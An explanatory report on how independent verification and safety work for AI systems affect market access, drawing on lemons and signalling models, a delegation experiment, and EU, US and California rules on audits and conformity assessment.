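# How independent AI verification and safety work affect market access and firm investment decisions

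## What safety work and outside verification are, and how they could open markets

AI safety work is spending that changes how an AI system behaves or how well it withstands attack. It covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests, red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its faults before outsiders do), building safeguards around the model, and securing the computers that hold it. In verification, a party independent of the seller checks whether the seller's claims about its system or practices are true. This informs other people about the system but doesn't alter it.

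Firms already pay for safety work and outside verification for reasons such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. Researchers, governments and industry bodies have recently argued that there is a commercial reason too. Many buyers cannot judge an AI product for themselves, and economists call this gap between what the seller and the buyer know about its quality information asymmetry. A regulator, customer, insurer or investor may respond by setting an access condition, which is a requirement a seller must meet before they will deal with it. Customers or jurisdictions that set such a condition about safety or reliability form a trusted market, where only firms that can prove their claims can sell.

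### Two separate purchases

Suppose a company sells a bank an AI customer-service agent that answers account holders' questions and carries out simple tasks, such as blocking a lost card. The company might spend six months on safety work: training the agent never to reveal one customer's balance to another, hiring red-teamers to trick it, and capping the refunds it can grant without a human's approval. This work makes the agent safer, but without outside verification, the bank's risk department has only the company's word for it, and a rival that did none of the work can make the same claims.

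The company could instead leave the agent unchanged and pay a laboratory to check one claim on its website, for example that the agent leaks account details in fewer than one in 10,000 hostile attempts. The laboratory makes the attempts and reports to the bank how many caused a leak. For a company whose agent was already good, this may be the better use of the money.

Outside verification often leads to safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, reports that British and American government testers found safety problems in new models that the developers then fixed before release. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a similar case at Zoom. After its encryption was criticized during the pandemic, the video-call company hired the security firms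 Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its product, then strengthened it. Such repairs are safety work that a company must still decide to pay for, and it can choose to leave the problems unfixed after a bad report.

The bank's vendor has probably built its agent on a larger developer's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A small vendor may therefore be unable to buy complete verification at any price, because its supplier controls access to that model.

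### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks a particular claim. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the usual vocabulary for such checks. It defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence, and applies the term to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. It uses validation for claims about future use, and validation confirms only that a claim is plausible. A laboratory can verify for the bank that the agent leaked twice in 20,000 attempts last March, but any claim about how the agent will behave next year, after the vendor has updated the model, is a forecast that the laboratory can at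 most find plausible.

An audit is a structured examination against criteria set in advance, and it usually combines verifying claims with assessing systems and practices. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, repeats the ISO definition, "third-party attestation". Its companion page, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, notes, from the same standard, that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee, so a bank that wants compensation when an AI agent makes a mistake still has to write that into the contract.

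Assurance is the general name for evaluations, audits and certificates that give others reason to rely on a claim. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and traces the word to accountancy.

| Activity | In the bank's case | Who performs it | Who usually pays |
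|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Counting leaks in 20,000 hostile attempts | The vendor, the bank or an outside laboratory | Whoever commissions it; for the most capable models, also governments and philanthropists |
| Audit | Reading incident logs, interviewing staff and testing the agent against a security standard | The vendor's internal auditors, the bank's or an outside firm | The vendor, unless the bank sends its own auditors |
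| Certification | Stating that the vendor meets the standard | An outside certification body | The vendor applying for the certificate |
| Assurance | Any of these, with the results passed on to the bank | Any of these parties | Any of these payers |

Sources define "audit" and "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" for one that also covers the process behind it, while other researchers call both together an audit. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the policy organisation Fathom, counts only independent work as assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also includes checks that developers and deployers carry out themselves. A buyer who receives an "audit report" therefore has to find out who did the examination and what it covered.

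ISO/IEC classify examiners by their relation to the product. The first party is the seller, or a consultant working under the seller's control. The second party has a user's interest in the product, as the bank does. A third party is independent of the seller and has no such interest. The bank's own security team is also independent of the seller, so its tests count as verification, but they help the seller with only one customer. The seller can show a third party's report to many other banks. Avoiding repeated tests is a large part of why Brundage and colleagues favor shared assessments, which they expect to help most when the buyer has few AI experts of its own. A report from Imperial College London on defence and security lists skills shortages in government among the reasons for wanting outside checks.

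Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes third parties as either firms that work for a fee or researchers from universities and civil society. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and treat freedom from bias and conflicts of interest as a separate property, impartiality. A laboratory that a vendor pays for one job can therefore count as a third party and still have a financial incentive to please its client. The standard example is Enron. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recounts how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could fund the audits instead. Brundage and colleagues list all these options but don't yet recommend any, because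 there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Three kinds of access

People who say that verification "opens markets" may mean any of three things.

The strongest is **legal permission to sell**. Some laws bar a company from placing a product on the market until a conformity assessment has shown that it meets the relevant requirements.

**Eligibility for a contract** is narrower. The product is lawful, but a particular buyer will not consider a bid without proof. For example, the US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification sets three tiers of security requirements for suppliers and makes verification of compliance mandatory.

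The weakest is **a better chance of winning**. Nobody demands the certificate, but it may settle a doubt or break a tie.

One product can involve more than one of these. Mercedes-Benz worked early with German regulators on Drive Pilot, its automated driving system, and obtained legal permission for its use at up to 95 km/h. The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that the approval gives the company an advantage over competitors among fleet buyers who favour suppliers ready for certification. That claim is about winning orders and needs separate evidence.

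The financial value of a certificate can vary widely depending on how it affects a vendor's access to buyers. Suppose the agent vendor bids for ten bank contracts a year, each worth £200,000 in profit, and normally wins one in five, for an expected annual profit of £400,000. If a certificate only improves its chances to one in four, the gain is £100,000 a year. If four of the ten banks refuse to consider uncertified vendors, the certificate restores the vendor's usual chance at those four, worth £160,000 a year. If the law bars uncertified agents altogether, the full £400,000 depends on the certificate. Even then, the certificate only allows the vendor to compete, and it would still expect to lose four bids out of five.

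Insurers and investors also set conditions, which firms must meet to get insurance and capital. These affect sales indirectly, for instance when a bank requires its suppliers to carry insurance.

### The market-access argument

Tomei and colleagues give one of the fullest statements of the argument. They treat uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure that keeps large companies from adopting the technology, and they describe four channels through which markets could reward a firm for reducing it:

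- **Insurance.** Insurers charge more for higher risks, set minimum standards and exclude what they will not cover. In cyber insurance, firms with weak security can pay more or fail to get a policy.
- **Assurance.** Auditors and certifiers check what a company claims and usually make the outcome public.
- **Procurement.** Large buyers write standards for their suppliers, as the US military does, and Walmart and Apple.
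- **Investor due diligence.** Investors examine a company's risks and prospects before they put money in.

A company that lowers its risk can attract capital, get better terms and win more contracts, which gives its competitors a reason to lower their own risk. The paper does not claim that market forces alone would protect society.

Assurance differs from the others in that list because auditors supply evidence rather than buying from the vendor or lending to it. Insurers, purchasing departments and investors can act on that evidence, so an audit report earns the vendor money only if at least one of them cares about it.

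Tomei and colleagues also put the role of information into a formula. The value that an investor places on an AI project, after allowing for risk, is

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. That dislike varies with the information asymmetry, I:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

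Here λ₀ is the investor's caution under full transparency, and s determines whether ignorance makes the investor more or less cautious. Suppose the expected return is 100, the standard deviation is 30, λ₀ = 1 and I = 1. If s is 0.5, λ rises to about 1.65 and the investor values the project at about 51. Removing the asymmetry raises that value by nearly 20, to 70. If s is −0.5, which roughly describes an investor caught up in a boom, λ falls to about 0.61 and the investor values the project at about 82, so the same information lowers the value to 70. The figures are only illustrative, but the sign of s matters a good deal because, in this model, information helps the seller only where ignorance had made investors more cautious.

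Others have made parts of the same case. Brundage and colleagues stress adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety while less careful ones make similar claims without spending as much. They expect audits to become a normal part of entering the market. According to Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, buyers have no reliable independent way to know whether a system will perform as promised, and vendors of good systems cannot credibly distinguish them from weak ones. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* traces demand for outside checks to regulation, liability or market expectations, and finds that this demand is still lower than the value of the checks would justify. Some of these advocates have a stake in the answer. Resaro sells assurance, and some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test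 or insure AI.

Reduced to its steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Valuable sales are closed, or harder to win, without verification.
2. Verification tells safer sellers from less safe ones.
3. The firm that pays keeps enough of the benefit.
4. That benefit exceeds the cost.

Each can be false while the others are true. The first is false if banks choose their agents on price and never ask for a report, or if the developer is not trying to sell to such customers. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that does not prioritize outside deployment. The second is false if the test is so easy that a careless vendor also passes, or so narrow that it misses the faults that matter.

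The third premise concerns who gains. Account holders whose details stay private benefit but pay the vendor nothing for it. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Competitors may gain too, because an auditor who works with several companies can carry good practices from one to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this as an advantage of the system, but it lets competitors benefit from practices that another firm paid to develop.

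Fourth, a certificate can open a real market that is too small to cover the cost of certification, which includes staff time and delay as well as the auditor's fee. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could move a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. Accounting rules determine when such costs reduce reported profit, but not whether the spending earns a return.

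The second premise is the one that connects the certificate to the safety work. Suppose the law requires a certificate for bank agents, but the test is easy. The vendor needs the certificate to sell, keeps the profit from those sales and earns far more than the fee, so the other three premises hold. Its finance director should approve the certificate. But the agent would pass without another six months of safety training, so market access gives the director no reason to approve that training.

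## Why buyers may pay more when quality is verified

A certificate can earn a vendor money only if buyers would otherwise treat that vendor like its less careful rivals. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why they might, using the example of used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars left on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

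In Akerlof's model this can continue until nobody trades. Car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p.

Akerlof counted the lost sales as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to cheated buyers' losses. He also noted that when buyers judge products by the average quality in the market, a seller who improves its product raises the average for everyone but receives little of the gain. This gives an AI vendor a reason not to do safety work.

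Akerlof lists several ways sellers can get around the problem: guarantees, which move the risk onto the seller; brand names, which customers can punish by not buying again; and licences. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) add that guarantees tend to cover only narrow failures and that a brand takes time and money to build. Independent ratings can therefore matter most to newcomers. Dranove and Jin cite the common view that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* magazine were critical to Japanese carmakers' entry into the American market in the 1970s.

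### A worked example

Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe one is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to supply. An unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 60, the average of 100 and 20. That does not cover the 70 it costs to supply a safe system, so sellers of safe systems leave the market. Buyers realise only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 20. The market loses the gain of 30 that each safe system would have produced.

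Suppose an auditor offers to examine systems for 15 each, and safe systems always pass. A seller of a safe system can then charge 100 and earn 100 − 70 − 15 = 15.

An unsafe seller might also apply for a certificate. Without one it sells at 20 and earns 10, but with one it could sell at 100, which is 80 more. If its chance of passing is p, applying raises its revenue by 80p on average and costs 15, so it gains on average only if p is greater than 15/80, or about 19%.

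Above that threshold, the certificate loses its value quickly. If unsafe systems pass 20% of the time, a third of the unsafe sellers will apply. Enough of them pass to lower the price of a certified system to 95, and the remaining unsafe sellers then have nothing to gain from applying. Safe sellers still earn 10. At a pass rate of about 23%, the certified price falls to 85, which just covers a safe seller's costs, including the audit. If the test is any easier, the safe sellers leave again. A higher fee would deter more unsafe sellers, but safe sellers have to pay it too. At a fee of 30, the threshold rises to 37.5%, but the safe seller's profit is gone.

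Suppose now that a vendor can choose which kind of system to build, and that the extra 60 the safe one costs is spent on safety work. Without an audit, the vendor builds the unsafe system and earns 10. If a reliable audit costs 15, the safe system earns 15, so the vendor gains 5 by doing the safety work. If the audit costs 25, the safe system earns only 5, and the vendor does better to build the unsafe one. An audit can therefore be cheap enough to keep existing safe sellers in the market but too expensive to make safety work worthwhile for other vendors.

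The example also assumes that the seller keeps the whole benefit. If two certified vendors compete for the same bank and their products are otherwise identical, each will undercut the other until the price is close to 85, and the bank keeps the difference. Shapiro and Vu (2025) model this kind of competition in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*. In their model, the seller with the better rating earns the difference between what buyers would pay for the two products, and neither seller earns anything if the ratings are equal.

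Certifier errors can then help sellers by making identical products look different. In the model, accurate certification is still more profitable when buyers care only about expected quality, but inaccurate certification can be more profitable when buyers especially dislike getting less than they expected. In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory markets, sellers earned more with inaccurate certification. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100. Vendors with fairly similar products may therefore have little reason to want an accurate test.

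### When a signal is believable

The 19% threshold is a case of a more general rule that Spence (1973) worked out for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see in advance how productive applicants will be, but they can see their education. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2, and education does not change either figure. Each unit of education requires money and effort worth 1 from the less productive group and 0.5 from the more productive group.

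Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting y* units costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers y*/2. The less productive workers don't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and employers then find that the educated workers are more productive, as they believed. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

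The audit works in the same way. A safe seller pays 15 for its certificate. An unsafe seller with a 10% chance of passing would need ten attempts on average, costing 150, to get a certificate worth 80 to it. A badge that any vendor could buy at the same price, such as membership in an industry association, would not separate safe sellers from unsafe ones, whatever the price. The unsafe seller would gain 80 from it and the safe one only 30, so any price high enough to deter the unsafe seller would also deter the safe one.

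Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If Spence's two groups are equal in size and nobody gets an education, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1. The more productive get 2 minus the cost of their education, which leaves them with less than 1.5 whenever the required level of education, y*, is above 1. Nothing in the model pushes that requirement down to the lowest level that separates the groups. Employers' beliefs are confirmed whether they require 1.1 units or 1.9. In the same way, a trusted market could settle on an expensive audit when a cheaper one would have separated the sellers equally well.

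Whether verification creates value or only moves it between sellers depends on whether safe sellers would stay in the market without it. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe systems, the safe ones go unsold without audits, and the total gain from trade is 500. Audits raise it to 1,250. If 75 of the 100 systems are safe instead, buyers will pay 80 for an unverified system, so the safe sellers stay and the total gain is 2,500 without audits. Each safe seller can still raise its profit from 10 to 15 by getting a certificate, so they all do. They spend 1,125 on audits that don't change which systems are sold, and the total gain falls to 1,375. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note on Spence's model, Autor makes the general point that a free market can produce more information than is worth its cost. The totals here leave out any harm to outsiders and any safety work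 that the prospect of a certificate brings about, and counting those could change the conclusion.

Safe sellers that cannot get an audit fare worst. In the market with 75 safe systems, they could earn 10 each without a certificate. Once most of the others have certificates, buyers assume that an uncertified system is probably unsafe, and the price they will pay no longer covers the cost of a safe one. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find this effect in a model where certification is costly or imperfect. They show that certification can push some high-quality producers out of the market and leave society worse off. A small AI vendor whose supplier won't let auditors examine the underlying model could face this problem.

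### Why good sellers don't always disclose

Theory predicts that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will do so voluntarily. Suppose five vendors have systems worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60, so the two best vendors gain by publishing their evidence. The other three now average 40, so the vendor at 60 publishes too, and then the vendor at 40. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer that its system is worth 20. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman derived the result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom derived it in the same year. Where it holds, a law requiring sellers to disclose is unnecessary.

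In practice, many sellers don't disclose their quality. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could choose whether to post online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted grades from only 58% of later inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers' best explanation is that the better restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need them. A famous AI developer might skip a certificate for the same reason, while a startup would need one.

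Dranove and Jin trace incomplete disclosure to the theory's assumptions, starting with the one that proof is free. If proof costs 15, the vendor whose system is worth 40 would keep 25 after publishing. It stays silent because it gets 30 by doing so alongside the worst vendor. The choice of test also affects how many sellers take part. According to *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a certifier that maximises profit will choose a design that only partially informs the market. A regulator that wants as much transparency as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and publish the result.

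Sellers may not know the quality of their own products either. If testing costs money and the law requires them to publish every result, some will prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A rule that AI vendors must publish every red-teaming result could similarly lead them to do less red-teaming.

Competitors can also share an interest in withholding information. Hotz and Xiao show that when buyers differ in their tastes, better information can make them more sensitive to price, so even a high-quality firm may choose not to disclose its quality, although disclosure is free. According to Dranove and Jin, no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all brands.

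Finally, unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that buys an AI agent every few years gets little such feedback.

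Access conditions can help with these obstacles, since a buyer that refuses to deal with sellers that disclose nothing does not have to guess what their silence means. But a condition that covers only one aspect of quality can backfire. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose one aspect invest in it and cut back on the others. If buyers ask only for an accuracy score, a vendor has a reason to move money from safety to accuracy.

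### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) adapted Akerlof's market into an experiment on AI. Each of the 330 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten on each of three tasks: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Immediately afterward, they learned whether the answer was correct, and ten new systems replaced the old ones.

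Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth £0.10, so delegating a decision earned an average of 27 coins with a good system and 4.5 with a bad one. The researchers expected people deciding for themselves to be right about 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins on average.

The study used a 3 × 2 design with 50 people in each of the six groups. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants saw either the systems' names alone or the names with an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail in use. Another 30 people formed a benchmark group with full disclosure. They chose among nine bad systems and one good one, and saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality score, so they could always identify the good system.

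| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure helped most where most systems were good, but it also made AI worth using where six systems in ten were bad. In that market, picking a system blindly earned an average of 3 coins less per decision than the expected result of deciding alone, while picking one with a high score earned 3 more. People who saw the scores did about as well there as in the market with only three bad systems.

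But while the scores changed which systems people chose, they did not make people hand over more decisions. Better sellers would therefore have gained customers from worse ones while the market stayed the same size. At least where the information is incomplete, this counts against Tomei and colleagues' claim that uncertainty holds back adoption, which is one part of the market-access argument.

People also misjudged how common bad systems were. They overestimated the number when three in ten were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, they handed over about 60% of decisions in the best market and 33% in the worst, where doing so lost money on average with or without the scores. In Akerlof's model, buyers know the average quality and pay accordingly. Buyers who overestimate it will keep bad sellers in business and see less reason to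 ask for proof.

Full disclosure worked much better, adding about three correct answers in ten compared with no disclosure in the same market. Even so, these participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, nearly a fifth of the 810 they could have expected from delegating every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but they did not test these explanations.

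The experiment cannot show whether buyers would pay a higher price for a verified system, because the researchers fixed the price. The simulated sellers also did not pay for the scores, decide whether to show them, or leave the market. Studies of certified products in real markets are better evidence on those points.

Corporate buyers also differ from experiment participants earning ten pence per correct answer. A bank can run a pilot, hire experts, negotiate the price and write penalties into the contract. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to firms that have some direct but imperfect information. A bank that can test an agent itself may need a certificate less, but a purchasing manager who expects to be blamed for a failure may want one even after a successful pilot. A consumer experiment cannot show which of these effects matters more.

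The results may carry over even less well to safety. A bad system in the experiment was wrong 85% of the time, and participants saw each mistake at once. Safety failures can be rare and hard to notice. If an agent leaks account details once in 10,000 conversations, a pilot of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no leak. That makes outside verification more useful to a buyer who cares about leaks. But buyers may care less about leaks than participants cared about mistakes, because participants who chose a bad system lost their own coins, whereas much of the harm from a leak falls on the account holders.

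## When law or government purchasing requires verification

Buyers who are not suspicious enough of sellers that offer no proof will not demand it, but governments can demand it for them. They can forbid a sale until someone has checked the product, refuse to buy from firms without a certificate, give audited firms an advantage in court, or ask companies to commit to an audit. The value of each measure to a seller depends on what companies cannot do without outside verification.

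| Rule | What a seller cannot do without an outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: biometric systems that don't fully follow official standards | Sell the system in the EU | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI for hiring, education or credit decisions | Nothing, because the seller assesses itself | From 2 December 2027 |
| American and British security rules for government suppliers | Win the contracts they cover | Already in use |
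| Illinois SB 315: developers of the most capable models | Comply with state law | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Cite an audit under a state-identified standard if sued | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| White House commitment | Keep its promise; its sales are unaffected | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to barring the sale of unverified AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it applies to any company placing an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and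 law enforcement as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers can often do this without an outside inspector.

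The bank's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk, since answering questions and blocking lost cards are not on the list. It probably would if the vendor added a feature that judged customers' creditworthiness. Even then, the vendor would do its own assessment. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers follow "internal control" for every use in Annex III except biometrics, which means they examine their own quality management and documentation without an outsider. A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

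For the credit feature, the Act requires the vendor to do safety work and keep records of it, but gives the vendor no reason to buy verification. A bank could still ask for an outside report.

The Act is stricter about biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by their physical characteristics or infer their emotions. The procedure depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that has applied them fully can assess itself or hire a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if there are no harmonised standards and the Commission has not issued common specifications in their place. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority,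 a public regulator acts as the notified body.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, then continues to monitor the management system. The provider cannot lawfully sell the product without this verification.

How many companies will need a notified body's certificate depends largely on when the standards are finished. The European Commission reports that CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for writing them, missed their August 2025 deadline. If neither standards nor common specifications exist when the duties begin, every biometrics vendor will need a notified body. If the standards arrive in time, a vendor that follows them can skip the outside check because its system is presumed to comply. The certificate might therefore be required at first, then become optional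 for vendors that follow the standards once they are available.

Products that already fall under EU safety law follow that law's own assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. If a medical device needs assessment by a notified body, the same body can assess its AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI to a product, but they must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements. The amendment also removes machinery from this system and instead requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

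### The new dates and what they do to incentives

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. It moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late.

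Companies that prepared early have lost some of the return on their spending. For example, a biometrics vendor that earns €400,000 a year in the EU might have paid for an assessment in time for August 2026. During the sixteen-month delay, it could legally have earned the same €533,000 or so without the assessment. Its finance director may therefore wait longer before paying for the next certificate.

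If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without additional certification until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It could also discourage safety work, because a major redesign to fix a fault would bring the system under the full rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

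Once a system has passed its assessment, any substantial modification requires a new one. However, if a system keeps learning after release, its provider can make changes without a new assessment as long as the original documentation described them. Most AI vendors update their products often, so verification will be a recurring expense for them unless they keep their updates minor or plan them in advance.

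The Act could also help small vendors whose audits depend on access to a supplier's model. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Breaching this duty can lead to a fine. But a company that sells an ordinary AI system can state that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one, and it then owes no documentation to a customer who does so anyway. A developer that finds the duty burdensome could use such a statement to keep its customers out of high-risk markets.

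Smaller firms can also submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This should lower the cost of an assessment, although the firms must still meet the same requirements.

One part of the amendment makes market access depend on safety work without requiring verification. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the measures that could count. A developer of an image generator therefore has to pay for safeguards to stay in the EU market. No outside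 body has to approve them first, but an independent test could be useful evidence if a regulator later challenged the product.

The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to other uses in Annex III, including credit and hiring. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. A vendor of hiring software might reasonably prepare for an outside assessment, but the Commission might never require one.

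### Selling to governments

A government can also refuse to buy from unverified sellers without restricting what they sell to others. The established examples concern computer security. FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, normally relies on an accredited outside assessor. An AI vendor selling a hosted service to an agency therefore usually needs such an assessment or has to run its product on a platform that already has one.

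The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification has three tiers. Suppliers assess themselves at the lowest tier. Contracts that involve more sensitive information can require an outside assessor, and the government does the assessment at the highest tier. In Britain, suppliers have needed a certificate called Cyber Essentials since 2014 to win central-government contracts that involve certain personal or sensitive information. To get the basic certificate, a supplier answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. A more demanding version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing.

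A seller that hasn't passed the required check cannot win these contracts, however good its product is. But the checks cover data and computer security, so an AI agent that invents the terms of a government loan could run on systems that pass all of them.

American rules on how AI behaves make the agency using it responsible for most of the testing. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it. M-25-22, which covers buying AI, requires agencies to include contract terms on data rights, switching suppliers and monitoring performance. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, adds that large language models sold to agencies must follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors must supply documents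 such as their acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model. None of these memoranda requires bidders to have an independent safety certificate.

An agency's own test can be a serious obstacle for a vendor whose product performs badly. But passing it, like passing a bank's own test, helps the vendor with only one customer. Federal purchasing under these rules gives an AI company much more reason to build a system that performs well in testing and to keep good records than to hire a safety auditor.

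### California and other states

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither stops an unaudited developer from selling anything.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organization, or IVO. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency choose IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set the application requirements, the criteria for judging applicants and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The deadline does not apply to the first appointments, so the state may not have any IVOs until some time after that date.

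There is a practical case for approving auditors before requiring audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most. A state that required audits before settling who could do them well might get many worthless reports. But this order also means California will create a supply of approved auditors before it creates any legal demand for them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO.

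The only legal benefit for an audited firm is in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system, where an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawmakers removed a much stronger protection that was in an earlier draft. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, describes a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system at the time of the injury. A court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the injured person rebutted that assumption.

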